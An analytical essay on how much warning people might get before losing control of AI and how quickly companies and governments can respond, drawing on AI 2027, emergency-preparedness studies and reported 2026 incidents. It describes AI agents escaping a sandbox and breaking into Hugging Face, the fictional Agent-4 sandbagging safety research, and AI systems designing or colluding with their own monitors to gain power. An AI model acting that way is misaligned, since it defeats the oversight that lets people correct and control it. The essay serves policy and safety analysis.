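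Barak and Edelman support this with test scores from the Swedish army. Men who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, while those who became chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored only about 0.85 above. If leading a company depended mainly on this kind of ability, they argue, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of scores, about three standard deviations above average. But these data are weak evidence about superhuman AI. They cover a narrow range of ability, whereas a superhuman AI might be able to think fifty times as fast as a competitor or run thousands of copies of itself.

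Barak and Edelman's better argument is that the AI would be competing with people who have AI help. They distinguish AI that pursues long-term goals from AI that does short-term jobs, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, and argue that people could use the second kind to defend themselves against the first. They imagine two firms, one run entirely by AI and the other by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and see no reason to expect the all-AI firm to win easily.

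Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, relies on a similar premise. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on a popular podcast. In LeCun's argument, everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as any AI that tries to manipulate them, and the assistant will block such attempts like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread quickly, so nobody keeps a decisive lead. The paper found that disputes over existential risk come mainly from different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect, and much less from different values.

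LeCun's forecast is doubtful for a fast takeoff. The attacking AI could get far ahead of everyone's assistants during the months in which a company keeps its strongest model to itself. Defenders also need AI they can trust, and monitoring systems trained in much the same way as the system they monitor may share its faults.

Speed is another difficulty. Grace expects people with AI tools to do about as well as independent AI systems on large, important projects, where a short delay to consult a tool hardly matters. But she thinks independent systems would have a substantial advantage when a strategic situation changes quickly. Speed also limits Barak and Edelman's argument, which makes a ten-year conspiracy by AI less plausible. A takeover might consist of a few short steps, such as breaking into the right computers, and they expect AI to surpass people at hacking. One reader of their essay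 added that an AI needs only one long-term plan that works.

Grace's own main doubt is about how much power comes from intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might spend all day getting a pot of water, while an ordinary person today can order drinks from across the ocean because they inherit the work of a whole society. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the greatest mathematicians of the century. We should therefore not expect an AI somewhat smarter than a person to outdo a whole society.

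This is convincing for a single system, but Grace says it doesn't rule out rapid progress by a large group of them. An AI company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers, more than the Manhattan Project employed. Such a group would still need things society provides, such as money, legal rights and positions of authority, and Grace points out that people can withhold them. For instance, AI systems usually earn no wages, because the proceeds of their work go to their owners.

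### Slow adoption

How soon AI gets positions of authority depends partly on how fast people adopt it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) view AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and stress that earlier technologies spread slowly and unpredictably. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, they distinguish invention (a new language model), innovation (a legal research tool based on it) and diffusion (law firms adopting the tool). In slides about the work, Narayanan says that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades".

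Many AI researchers have also expected a long delay between ability and use. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Progress over the past three years has made these dates look late, and researchers' answers vary a good deal with the wording of the question. Even so, the 69-year gap shows how slowly they expected employers to put such machines to work.

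If nobody has put AI in charge of power grids, banks or weapons, a hostile system has to get into them by itself, which takes time and might attract attention. Slow adoption would therefore help, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't rest their whole case for safety on it. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that slow diffusion supports their view of the labour market, while their argument about people misusing AI depends on resilience, meaning many defences across society rather than a single barrier that might fail.

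### A takeover through computers alone

The strongest reply to all these arguments is that a takeover may not need new physical technology or wide adoption. Luuk accepts this, and thinks an AI could both learn and gain control quickly if it can test its ideas on computers and reach something decisive through them.

Luuk proposes adding checkpoints, such as physical keys or approval by several people. In the digital scenario, ten checkpoints that each took as long as twenty tests raised the superintelligent agent's time from 10.5 units to 51.5. The ordinary agent's time rose by only about 60%, because it was already wasting so much time on useless ideas. If a test takes an hour, the checkpoints give people two days instead of ten hours. However, a real agent might find a way around the checkpoints, which the simulation did not allow. Luuk also notes that companies have a commercial incentive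 to remove approvals that slow them down.

AI agents sometimes act without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and they needed no new technology to do it. Lifland and colleagues wrote in August that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was yet secure against current AI agents.

Luuk considers a more pessimistic claim, that every complex system has a flaw that gives access to its most important controls and that a superintelligence would find it. If this is true, he says, restricting access is ultimately futile, and people can rely only on giving AI the right aims. He doesn't think this follows from superintelligence alone, because the AI would have to find the flaw, obtain what it needed to exploit it, and act before the defenders did. Whether it could do so depends on how each system is built. A data centre with a manual power switch is harder to capture than one that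 staff can operate only through software.

AI companies may lose control of their own research first. They adopt AI faster than anyone else, so slow adoption in law firms or hospitals would not protect them. An AI that writes most of a company's code, runs its experiments and checks the work of other models could choose its successor's aims while the company's products kept improving. Nobody would be hurt, and people could still cut the power, but they would have no obvious reason to.

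An AI at this stage would still depend on people to run power stations and make chips. This limits what it can do openly, but it doesn't guarantee that people can correct it, because they might keep everything running without knowing whose aims they were serving. In that case, Luuk's experiments would mostly delay the point at which AI could do without people, and people might have lost control long before then.

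Slow adoption outside AI companies could make the danger harder to see. Most people judge AI by the products they use and its effect on their work. If those change slowly while research inside the companies speeds up, the public and most officials could reasonably conclude that they have plenty of time.

### Thinking and building

In *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra suggests a way to locate this disagreement. She separates growth in AI's cognitive ability from growth in physical technology, such as batteries, materials, robots and spacecraft. She supposes that in 2028 AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields, and asks how many years of progress at the old human pace would then happen in each calendar year.

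| View | How AI improves AI | What happens to physical technology |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | Software research alone leads to vastly superhuman AI within months | It improves little during those months, then advances by centuries in months, weeks or days |
| Slow takeoff | The feedback loop also needs machines to automate the physical production of AI hardware | It visibly speeds up before AI can do all of science, and the world becomes unrecognisable within years |
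| Most sceptics, as Cotra understands them | Automating research makes no great difference | It advances slightly faster, or AI merely prevents a slowdown |

People who agree that AI will soon match the best scientists can still disagree about how dangerous that would be, because they can disagree about how much it would speed up physical technology. Cotra thinks this disagreement explains much of the remaining dispute about AI risk. A six-month lead in AI would probably give a country power over all the others if it became a lead of centuries in weapons technology, but it would matter much less if physical technology kept advancing at roughly its old pace.

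Luuk can accept the fast view's claim that software research might produce a superintelligence within months, but he denies its claim that the superintelligence could then develop centuries' worth of technology in weeks. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a further delay before people use whatever it develops. Neither objection makes the software stage easier to see from outside. On the fast view, anyone waiting for a jump in physical technology would be warned only after vastly superhuman AI existed.

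The distinction works less well for a takeover that needs no new physical technology. An AI could gain control using ordinary computers, money and persuasion, and leave advanced robots for later. This is roughly what happens in the best-known scenario of a fast takeoff.

### From first evidence to loss of control in *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, tell the story of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its research. The story splits into two endings in October 2027. In the one where OpenBrain keeps racing ahead, the main events are these:

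| Month in 2027 | What happens |
|---|---|
| January | Tests show that Agent-2 might be able to copy itself and evade detection if it escaped |
| March | Agent-3 becomes better than the best human programmers |
| September | Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research, and the safety team finds evidence that it is working against the company |
| October | Someone leaks the evidence to the press, and a new committee of company and government members votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 |
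| November | Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests, and OpenBrain starts using it internally |
| December | Senior politicians and military leaders come to rely on Agent-5, and people probably have their last plausible chance to keep control |

The evidence in September is indirect. When researchers add random noise to copies of Agent-4, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been deliberately doing it badly. Tools that read its internal states also keep finding signs that it is thinking about deception and AI takeover, but these tools have raised false alarms before. The safety team wants to go back to Agent-3, but company leaders hesitate because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.

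The warning interval is between three and four months if counted from this evidence, or nearly a year if counted from January's test of what Agent-2 could do. In September, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so even a month is a long time to deliberate.

In this story, researchers notice the signs and write a memo, a whistleblower publicises it, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a committee that hears both sides and votes, all within about two months. The vote takes place before it is too late, but the committee makes the wrong decision.

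People then give Agent-5 most of its power. AI 2027 stresses in its summary that humans "voluntarily give autonomy to seemingly aligned AIs" until the AIs have enough hard power to disempower them. Agent-5 has largely designed the system that monitors it, and Agent-4, one of the monitors, is on its side. In December it might be able to launch an open coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it keeps giving useful advice instead.

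In *AI 2027*, the robots arrive after people lose control. By the end of 2028, special economic zones run by AI are producing a million robots a month, with human workers following Agent-5's instructions through smartphones and smart glasses. The scenario therefore doesn't require any rapid physical invention before the loss of control, and Luuk's limit on experiments would hardly delay it.

A better objection is that governments adopt AI slowly. In the story, the US defence department integrates AI slowly in late 2026 because of bureaucracy and procurement rules. A year later, Agent-5 goes from internal use to advising cabinet-level officials in about a month. If governments adopted it at their usual speed, people would keep control of the state for longer, though they might already have lost control of OpenBrain's research.

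### What the authors argue for and what they assume

The dates come from quantitative forecasts. To estimate when AI would surpass human programmers, Kokotajlo and colleagues extended the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, which had recently been doubling every four months. For each later milestone, they estimated how long human researchers would need to reach it, then shortened that time according to how much AI would speed them up. They thought the progress they forecast for 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

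AI 2027's description of Agent-4's goals is much closer to a guess. It argues that training which rewards success at difficult tasks, but can check honesty only in narrow areas, may produce a system that treats honesty as an obstacle. But it acknowledges that there is no consensus about what goals advanced AI would have, and calls its account of the systems' psychology "best-guess speculation".

AI 2027 also assumes that by spring 2027 the leading systems will reason in long lists of numbers that people can't read. If the first AI researchers still thought mostly in English that accurately showed their reasoning, it says, people would notice bad goals much more easily and the story would be more optimistic. OpenAI's agents discussed their plans in plain words in July 2026, but models have since learned to solve harder problems without writing anything down.

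From October 2027 onward, the AI 2027 scenario is guesswork about the strategy of systems more capable than its authors, who compare the task to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. They avoid relying on superhuman persuasion. Although Agent-5 is extremely persuasive, they think the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. The plot does need officials who already want to believe that the system is safe, and a foreign rival close enough to frighten them.

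The committee's vote is the most important assumption in "AI 2027". The racing ending was written first because it seemed the most plausible to the team. A second ending starts from the same vote, but in it OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and people stay in control. Even in "AI 2027", therefore, loss of control doesn't follow from the technical forecasts alone.

### How the authors have revised it

AI 2027 has carried a note since November 2025 that 2027 was its authors' single most likely year at publication, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Eli Lifland's median for a superhuman programmer, for example, was 2030. Readers often mistook the scenario for the authors' average expectation.

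In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues judged that AI was progressing at about 70–90% of the story's pace, and that China had probably not merged its AI projects as the story predicted. Three months later, the group judged that reality was ahead of the story.

A change to their model in August matters more for the warning interval. The earlier version let software improvements take effect without counting the time needed to train a new model that used them. Adding this time made very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the three forecasters, also gave a one-in-four chance that overlooked bottlenecks would make the step from automated programming to AI that surpasses the top experts take at least six months. In the original story, the steps from a superhuman programmer to superintelligence take nine months in total.

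AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) places two strong American rivals one month behind OpenBrain, whereas the original scenario, *AI 2027*, put its competitors three to nine months behind. With a one-month lead, OpenBrain would expect a rival to overtake it if it shelved a suspicious model for five weeks.

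## How long a deliberate response takes

A one-month lead may give a company enough time to deal with a suspicious model, depending on who has to decide. An engineer can stop a program in minutes and a company's leaders can halt training within a day, but a parliament may need years to pass a law. A warning usually reaches them in that order, and any of them can hold it up.

### Inside the company

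The best-documented timeline comes from OpenAI. On 20 September 2026 an agent in a training run found a gap in its sandbox's network filter and sent questions to a chatbot outside the company. Stan reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (2026) that an alert went off about 12 minutes after the first question got through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

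Detection had become much faster since July, when OpenAI took eight days to notice the break-in at Hugging Face. Most of the delay now came from stopping a program on the company's own system, which should have been the easiest step.

OpenAI then paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked*, so it began on the day of the incident. It was the second such pause. OpenAI had responded to the first warning within days, but *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's security upgrades after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

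The September alert was also easy to interpret, because an agent that should have had no internet access was plainly using the internet. Leaders would find it harder to stop a valuable model over an ambiguous test result, and people who are worried may then have to appeal to someone above those leaders.

### From the company to the government

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the US government could respond in such a case. In its scenario, AI systems have been making a company's research two to three times as fast, and a new one makes it ten times as fast. Tests suggest that the new system can almost deceive the scientists overseeing it and may soon be able to hack its way out. The safety team asks for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because they think a less careful competitor would catch up. A few employees are worried enough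 to tell the government but don't know whom to contact.

In this scenario, the system far surpasses the best human scientists within a few days to a few months. Its earlier versions designed most of the mechanisms meant to control it. It persuades the company to give it more computing power and deploy it more widely, then tries to take over once it is confident of winning. The AI Futures Project estimates a speed-up of about 1.7 times due to AI in November 2026, just below the point where this scenario starts.

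Wasil and colleagues think that within 48 hours of detecting the signs, the government should halt development of the system, secure its weights and bring AI and national security experts together. Later steps, such as nationalising AI development or negotiating a treaty with China, would take weeks to years. Wasil and colleagues also found that the government could take a long time to learn of the danger, and the 48 hours begin only when it does.

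Under 2024 rules, companies had to report the results of formal safety tests, but not a dangerous ability that researchers noticed during development. A junior official who heard about it might not know whom to tell, and a senior official might not see why a system that is good at AI research threatens national security. Even if the warning got through, few officials had thought about what to do next. These findings come from working through scenarios, so they show where a warning could be delayed, but not for how long.

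In January 2025, President Trump revoked the order that contained the federal reporting rules. California has since given companies 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger. Chan and colleagues still find that existing reporting rules either don't adequately cover AI research inside companies or don't specify which figures to report.

Officials also take the subject more seriously. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July, and before the end of the month two members of Congress introduced a bill on shutting down dangerous AI systems. California's governor signed an executive order calling for plans on the same subject 59 days after the disclosure, and a Senate subcommittee held its hearing after 71 days. A junior official with a worrying report would now have more people to call. But none of these measures stops an AI system,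 and the incident had been over for weeks before the order and the hearing.

### Sixty days for a virus, thirty-nine months for a law

The first weeks of COVID-19 show how governments react to a warning that many of them can see. China locked down Wuhan on 23 January 2020, and Britain locked down 60 days later, on 23 March. Krakovna (2020), in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, points out that Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and expand testing, but most did not. As late as March, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu", and anyone who acted in time risked looking as if they were overreacting.

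Krakovna doubts that a slow takeoff would be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve. A slow takeoff is supposed to be safer because people can learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. Institutions had all of these advantages in the pandemic, but most wasted them, and she expects the same with AI.

The comparison with Covid-19 is too pessimistic in one respect, because fighting the virus required hundreds of millions of people to stay at home, whereas halting the most advanced AI training requires action at a few companies and data centres. It is too optimistic in other respects. Health ministries had dealt with epidemics before, and by March 2020 they could see full hospitals in Italy, whereas the first warning about AI might be a chart or a disputed test. Investors in AI companies would also lose money from a halt, and an AI system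 may be able to tell that it is being tested.

Most institutions acted within about two months, which is one reply to Krakovna. That would be quick enough if people had years of warning, but the growth models allow for an interval of only a few months, and a two-month response would use up much of it.

Practice may speed up responses, at least when a new warning resembles an old one. Krakovna later wrote that governments had generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus. But they did not always choose measures that could still work. Britain and Canada banned travel from affected countries after Omicron had begun spreading at home.

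Ordinary legislation is much slower. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act on 21 April 2021, and it entered into force more than 39 months later, on 1 August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose AI models took another year to apply. ChatGPT came out about halfway through the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for a kind of system that the original proposal had barely considered.

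An emergency law can take far less time than the AI Act's 39 months. The AI Act is a permanent, detailed set of rules for a market of 27 countries, and nobody negotiated it as an emergency measure. Britain's Coronavirus Act went from introduction to law in six days in March 2020. By then nearly everyone agreed that there was an emergency, and officials could build on a flu pandemic bill they had drafted years earlier. Reaching agreement and working out what the law should say take most of the time, and people can do some of both beforehand.

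Agreement between rival states can take the longest. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, slow communication between Washington and Moscow added to the danger of nuclear war. Both governments wanted a direct line afterwards, but they took nearly eight months to sign an agreement on one. An agreement to limit AI would require far more of each side. But two leaders who were frightened enough could agree on a temporary halt in one call, if each had a way to check that the other was complying.

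### What gets through in the meantime

A simple formula converts these delays into AI progress:

*progress during the response = response time × pace multiplier*

The pace multiplier is how many times faster AI progresses than at a baseline, here the pace of late 2026. Chan and colleagues' growth model eventually reaches a multiplier of 10. At that rate, AI would progress as much during a six-month response as it would in five years at the late-2026 pace.

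| Response | Time taken | Equivalent progress at ten times today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's staff stop a training run | 2.5 hours after the alert | About a day |
| A company reports an incident under California's normal deadline | Up to 15 days | 5 months |
| California's governor signs an order | 59 days after disclosure | 19 months |
| Britain locks down | 60 days after Wuhan | 20 months |
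| A US Senate subcommittee holds a hearing | 71 days after disclosure | Almost 2 years |
| Washington and Moscow agree on a direct line | 235 days after the crisis | More than 6 years |
| The EU passes the AI Act | 39 months after the proposal | 33 years |

The last rows are unrealistic, since nobody expects a tenfold pace to continue for years. The multiplier may also change during the response. If it rose steadily from 10 to 20 over six months, seven and a half years of progress would occur in that time.

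If AI made five years of progress in six months, the evidence about it would go out of date while people were discussing it. If a training run takes three months, two newer models will have finished training by the time a committee has deliberated for six months about one. Whether people would lose control in those six months depends on what the systems can do and whether they would try to escape.

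*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) imagines the last century replayed at ten times its speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the negotiators had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their decision would probably have been quite different and much riskier. The essay also imagines technology changing at its historical pace while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They would make more mistakes, even though they were no less intelligent.

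### Practising the response

Governments can find some of these delays in advance by rehearsing an emergency. Wasil and colleagues recommend regular drills, which would train staff and expose weak points such as an automatic stop that doesn't work. Chan and colleagues want countries to run war games about an intelligence explosion.

The published results so far are mostly about how people behave, not how quickly they respond. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game about competing to develop advanced AI. Players often reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically. The evidence consists of the organisers' impressions, and a game that fits years into a few hours can't measure how long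 a real cabinet would take to respond.

Britain's experience is a better test of whether rehearsals save time. In 2016 it held Exercise Cygnus, a simulation of a severe flu pandemic. The follow-up work produced the draft bill that helped the country pass an emergency law quickly in 2020. The exercise also showed that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic. The government had more than three years to fix this and was still badly prepared when COVID-19 arrived.

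### Seeing the warning sooner

Much of the time available to respond could pass before anyone outside the company knows a response is needed. Chan and colleagues propose that companies with the most advanced systems report a standard set of figures to governments and outside auditors. The figures would include AI's share of the research, the pace of efficiency gains, and how a company divides its research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. The spending breakdown would help to forecast an intelligence explosion. Companies would also report who decides to extend the internal use of a new system, how people oversee it, and any incidents.

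Some companies already publish part of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company allocates its computing. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitting that releasing the company's figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands. A company that is doing unusually well has the most reason to withhold its figures, and governments need those figures most, which is a good reason to make reporting compulsory.

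Reports also take time to write. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's August 2026 report covers events only up to 15 July. He thinks this gap would have seemed fine a year earlier. If progress sped up tenfold, a month-old report would miss what had previously been ten months' worth of progress.

Evaluators who work inside a company can avoid this delay. US nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors at power plants, and Wasil et al. and Chan et al. both suggest a similar arrangement for AI. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several organisations and give them the kind of access its own risk assessment teams have.

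METR's assessment of Anthropic was an early trial. Anthropic could redact any information that wasn't public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, say whether a conclusion depended heavily on the missing parts, and freely share its main conclusions about risk. This arrangement lets an evaluator raise the alarm, but officials would have to take much of the warning on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. In an emergency, they might spend days asking for that evidence before they acted. A government could shorten this step by routinely giving a few cleared officials the unredacted version.

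### Deciding in advance

Chan and colleagues argue that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, so people have to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. Wasil and colleagues suggest writing plans that list the signs that trigger them, the people to call at each company and computing provider, and the first steps to take.

Such a plan saves time only if the people who made it still intend to follow it when the warning signs appear. Anthropic, for example, committed in its original 2023 policy to pausing if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, arguing that if a careful developer stopped while others went ahead, the world could end up less safe.

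Anthropic kept a threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, which applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. On 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, it said it had met that threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

The threshold worked fairly well as an alarm. Anthropic declared it met based on a forecast, without waiting for proof, although METR had found it plausible that the July models had already passed it. The threshold was much less useful as a plan of action, because nearly nine months earlier Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The filing left open what anyone should do now that the company had reached the threshold.

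Anthropic's defence has some force. If several companies are almost equally advanced, one of them stopping would do little to delay dangerous systems. Withdrawing a promise is also more honest than keeping it on paper and breaking it. But these are reasons to make the commitment binding on all the leading companies, by law or by a contract between them, so that none can withdraw when keeping it becomes expensive. OpenAI's September pause shows that a company will sometimes stop without such a rule, but stopping for 11 days after an embarrassing incident is much easier than stopping for months because of a forecast.

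### Slowing the frontier

A different approach is to lengthen the interval by slowing AI down. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 of them have signed, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. It warns that progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control AI, and that society may need "the option to buy time". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI down, because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

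Four months later, OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI didn't say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

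OpenAI's preferred measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. In his reply of 4 December, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures and agreed that people must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight. But he saw drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. It doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could stay under the limit while further training of that kind made its models more dangerous. The two companies were discussing the same proposal within days of each other, but they still had no agreed measure a little over four months after their own staff had asked for the tools.

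*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting how companies use their chips. In its example, the share of a company's computing spent on making AI more capable falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. Capability research then has 30% of the computing it had before. If computing provides two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, and labour stays the same, total effort falls to about 45% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion at every leading company, a warning interval of six months would stretch to about 13 months. The effect would be larger if AI did most of the labour, because AI researchers also run on chips.

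Companies would have to log what every chip was doing and would have a strong reason to mislabel it. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think further auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, address the same problem by defining which work counts as capabilities work. The simplest rule would count everything a company does. They prefer a narrower rule that leaves room for safety research, but would rather restrict some harmless work than allow dangerous work.

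The hardest part of a deliberate response is getting all the leading developers to agree to join. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find this difficult. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the employees' statement, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". OpenAI says its own September pause came "at a real competitive cost".

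*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, contrary to the common objection that it would let China win. Chinese companies train their models partly on the output of American ones, so they would have weaker models to learn from, and spies would have less advanced algorithms to steal. This is a good argument while Chinese developers are behind and depend on American work. It doesn't show that they would slow down as much as American developers, and they would depend less on American work as they caught up. A US slowdown could therefore allow a limited amount of time to reach an international agreement.

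### AI advisers

If AI shortens the time between the first warning signs and loss of control, it might also speed up the response. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend building and testing AI tools now for forecasting, negotiating and advising decision-makers, and removing the bureaucratic obstacles that keep governments from using them. Chan and colleagues also recommend finding safe ways to bring AI into policymaking.

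How much AI could speed up a response depends on what takes up the time. Suppose a six-month response consists of four months of gathering evidence and drafting options, and two months of meetings, votes and talks with other countries. If AI did the first part ten times as fast, the whole response would still take about two months and twelve days. With AI progress at ten times its usual pace, about two years' worth would happen in that time. People would also have to shorten the meetings, votes and talks, and AI can't do that for them unless they let it make the decision.

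Officials would also have to trust their AI adviser. In *AI 2027*, they rely on the system they should be worried about, and in Wasil and colleagues' scenario, the system helps its allies in the company argue against safety measures. A government could use an older or weaker model that it had more reason to trust, but that model might not be able to interpret what the newest ones were doing. It would be safest to give AI only work that people can check, such as finding relevant records or drafting a legal order.

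### False alarms and emergency powers

A response that starts quickly will sometimes be set off by a false alarm. Suppose there is a 5% chance of a real emergency in any year, and a set of triggers catches nine out of ten real emergencies but also goes off by mistake in one year out of five. Fewer than one in five alarms would then be real. After two or three false alarms, officials might ignore the next alarm or raise the threshold so high that it came too late.

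The harm from false alarms depends on what each alarm sets off. If each led to an 11-day pause like OpenAI's, false alarms would take up about two days of training a year on average, a small loss in exchange for catching most emergencies. If an alarm led the government to nationalise the AI industry, one mistake could do lasting damage. So the first response should cause little disruption and be easy to reverse, and more drastic steps should wait for better evidence. A pause gives people time to collect that evidence if the danger comes from further training and not from copies of a system that have already escaped.

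Governments could also abuse emergency powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow down every company except one it favoured. The powers that Wasil and colleagues describe go further, and could put the most advanced AI under the control of a single government. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* points out that competition helps prevent such a concentration of power. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the concern is reasonable, because whoever controlled the only superhuman AI would be very hard to remove from office.

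A narrow power would reduce this risk without making the response much slower. For example, a law could let an official immediately halt specified training runs for 30 days at every company above a set capability level, and require a court or the legislature to approve any extension. The official could act before the whole question was settled, and a government that wanted to favour one company would have to halt that company too. Such an order could take effect within hours only if data centre operators had arranged in advance how to pause particular AI research workloads, as Chan and colleagues suggest. The legislature would then have a month to decide what comes next, about half the time the Senate took to hold a hearing.
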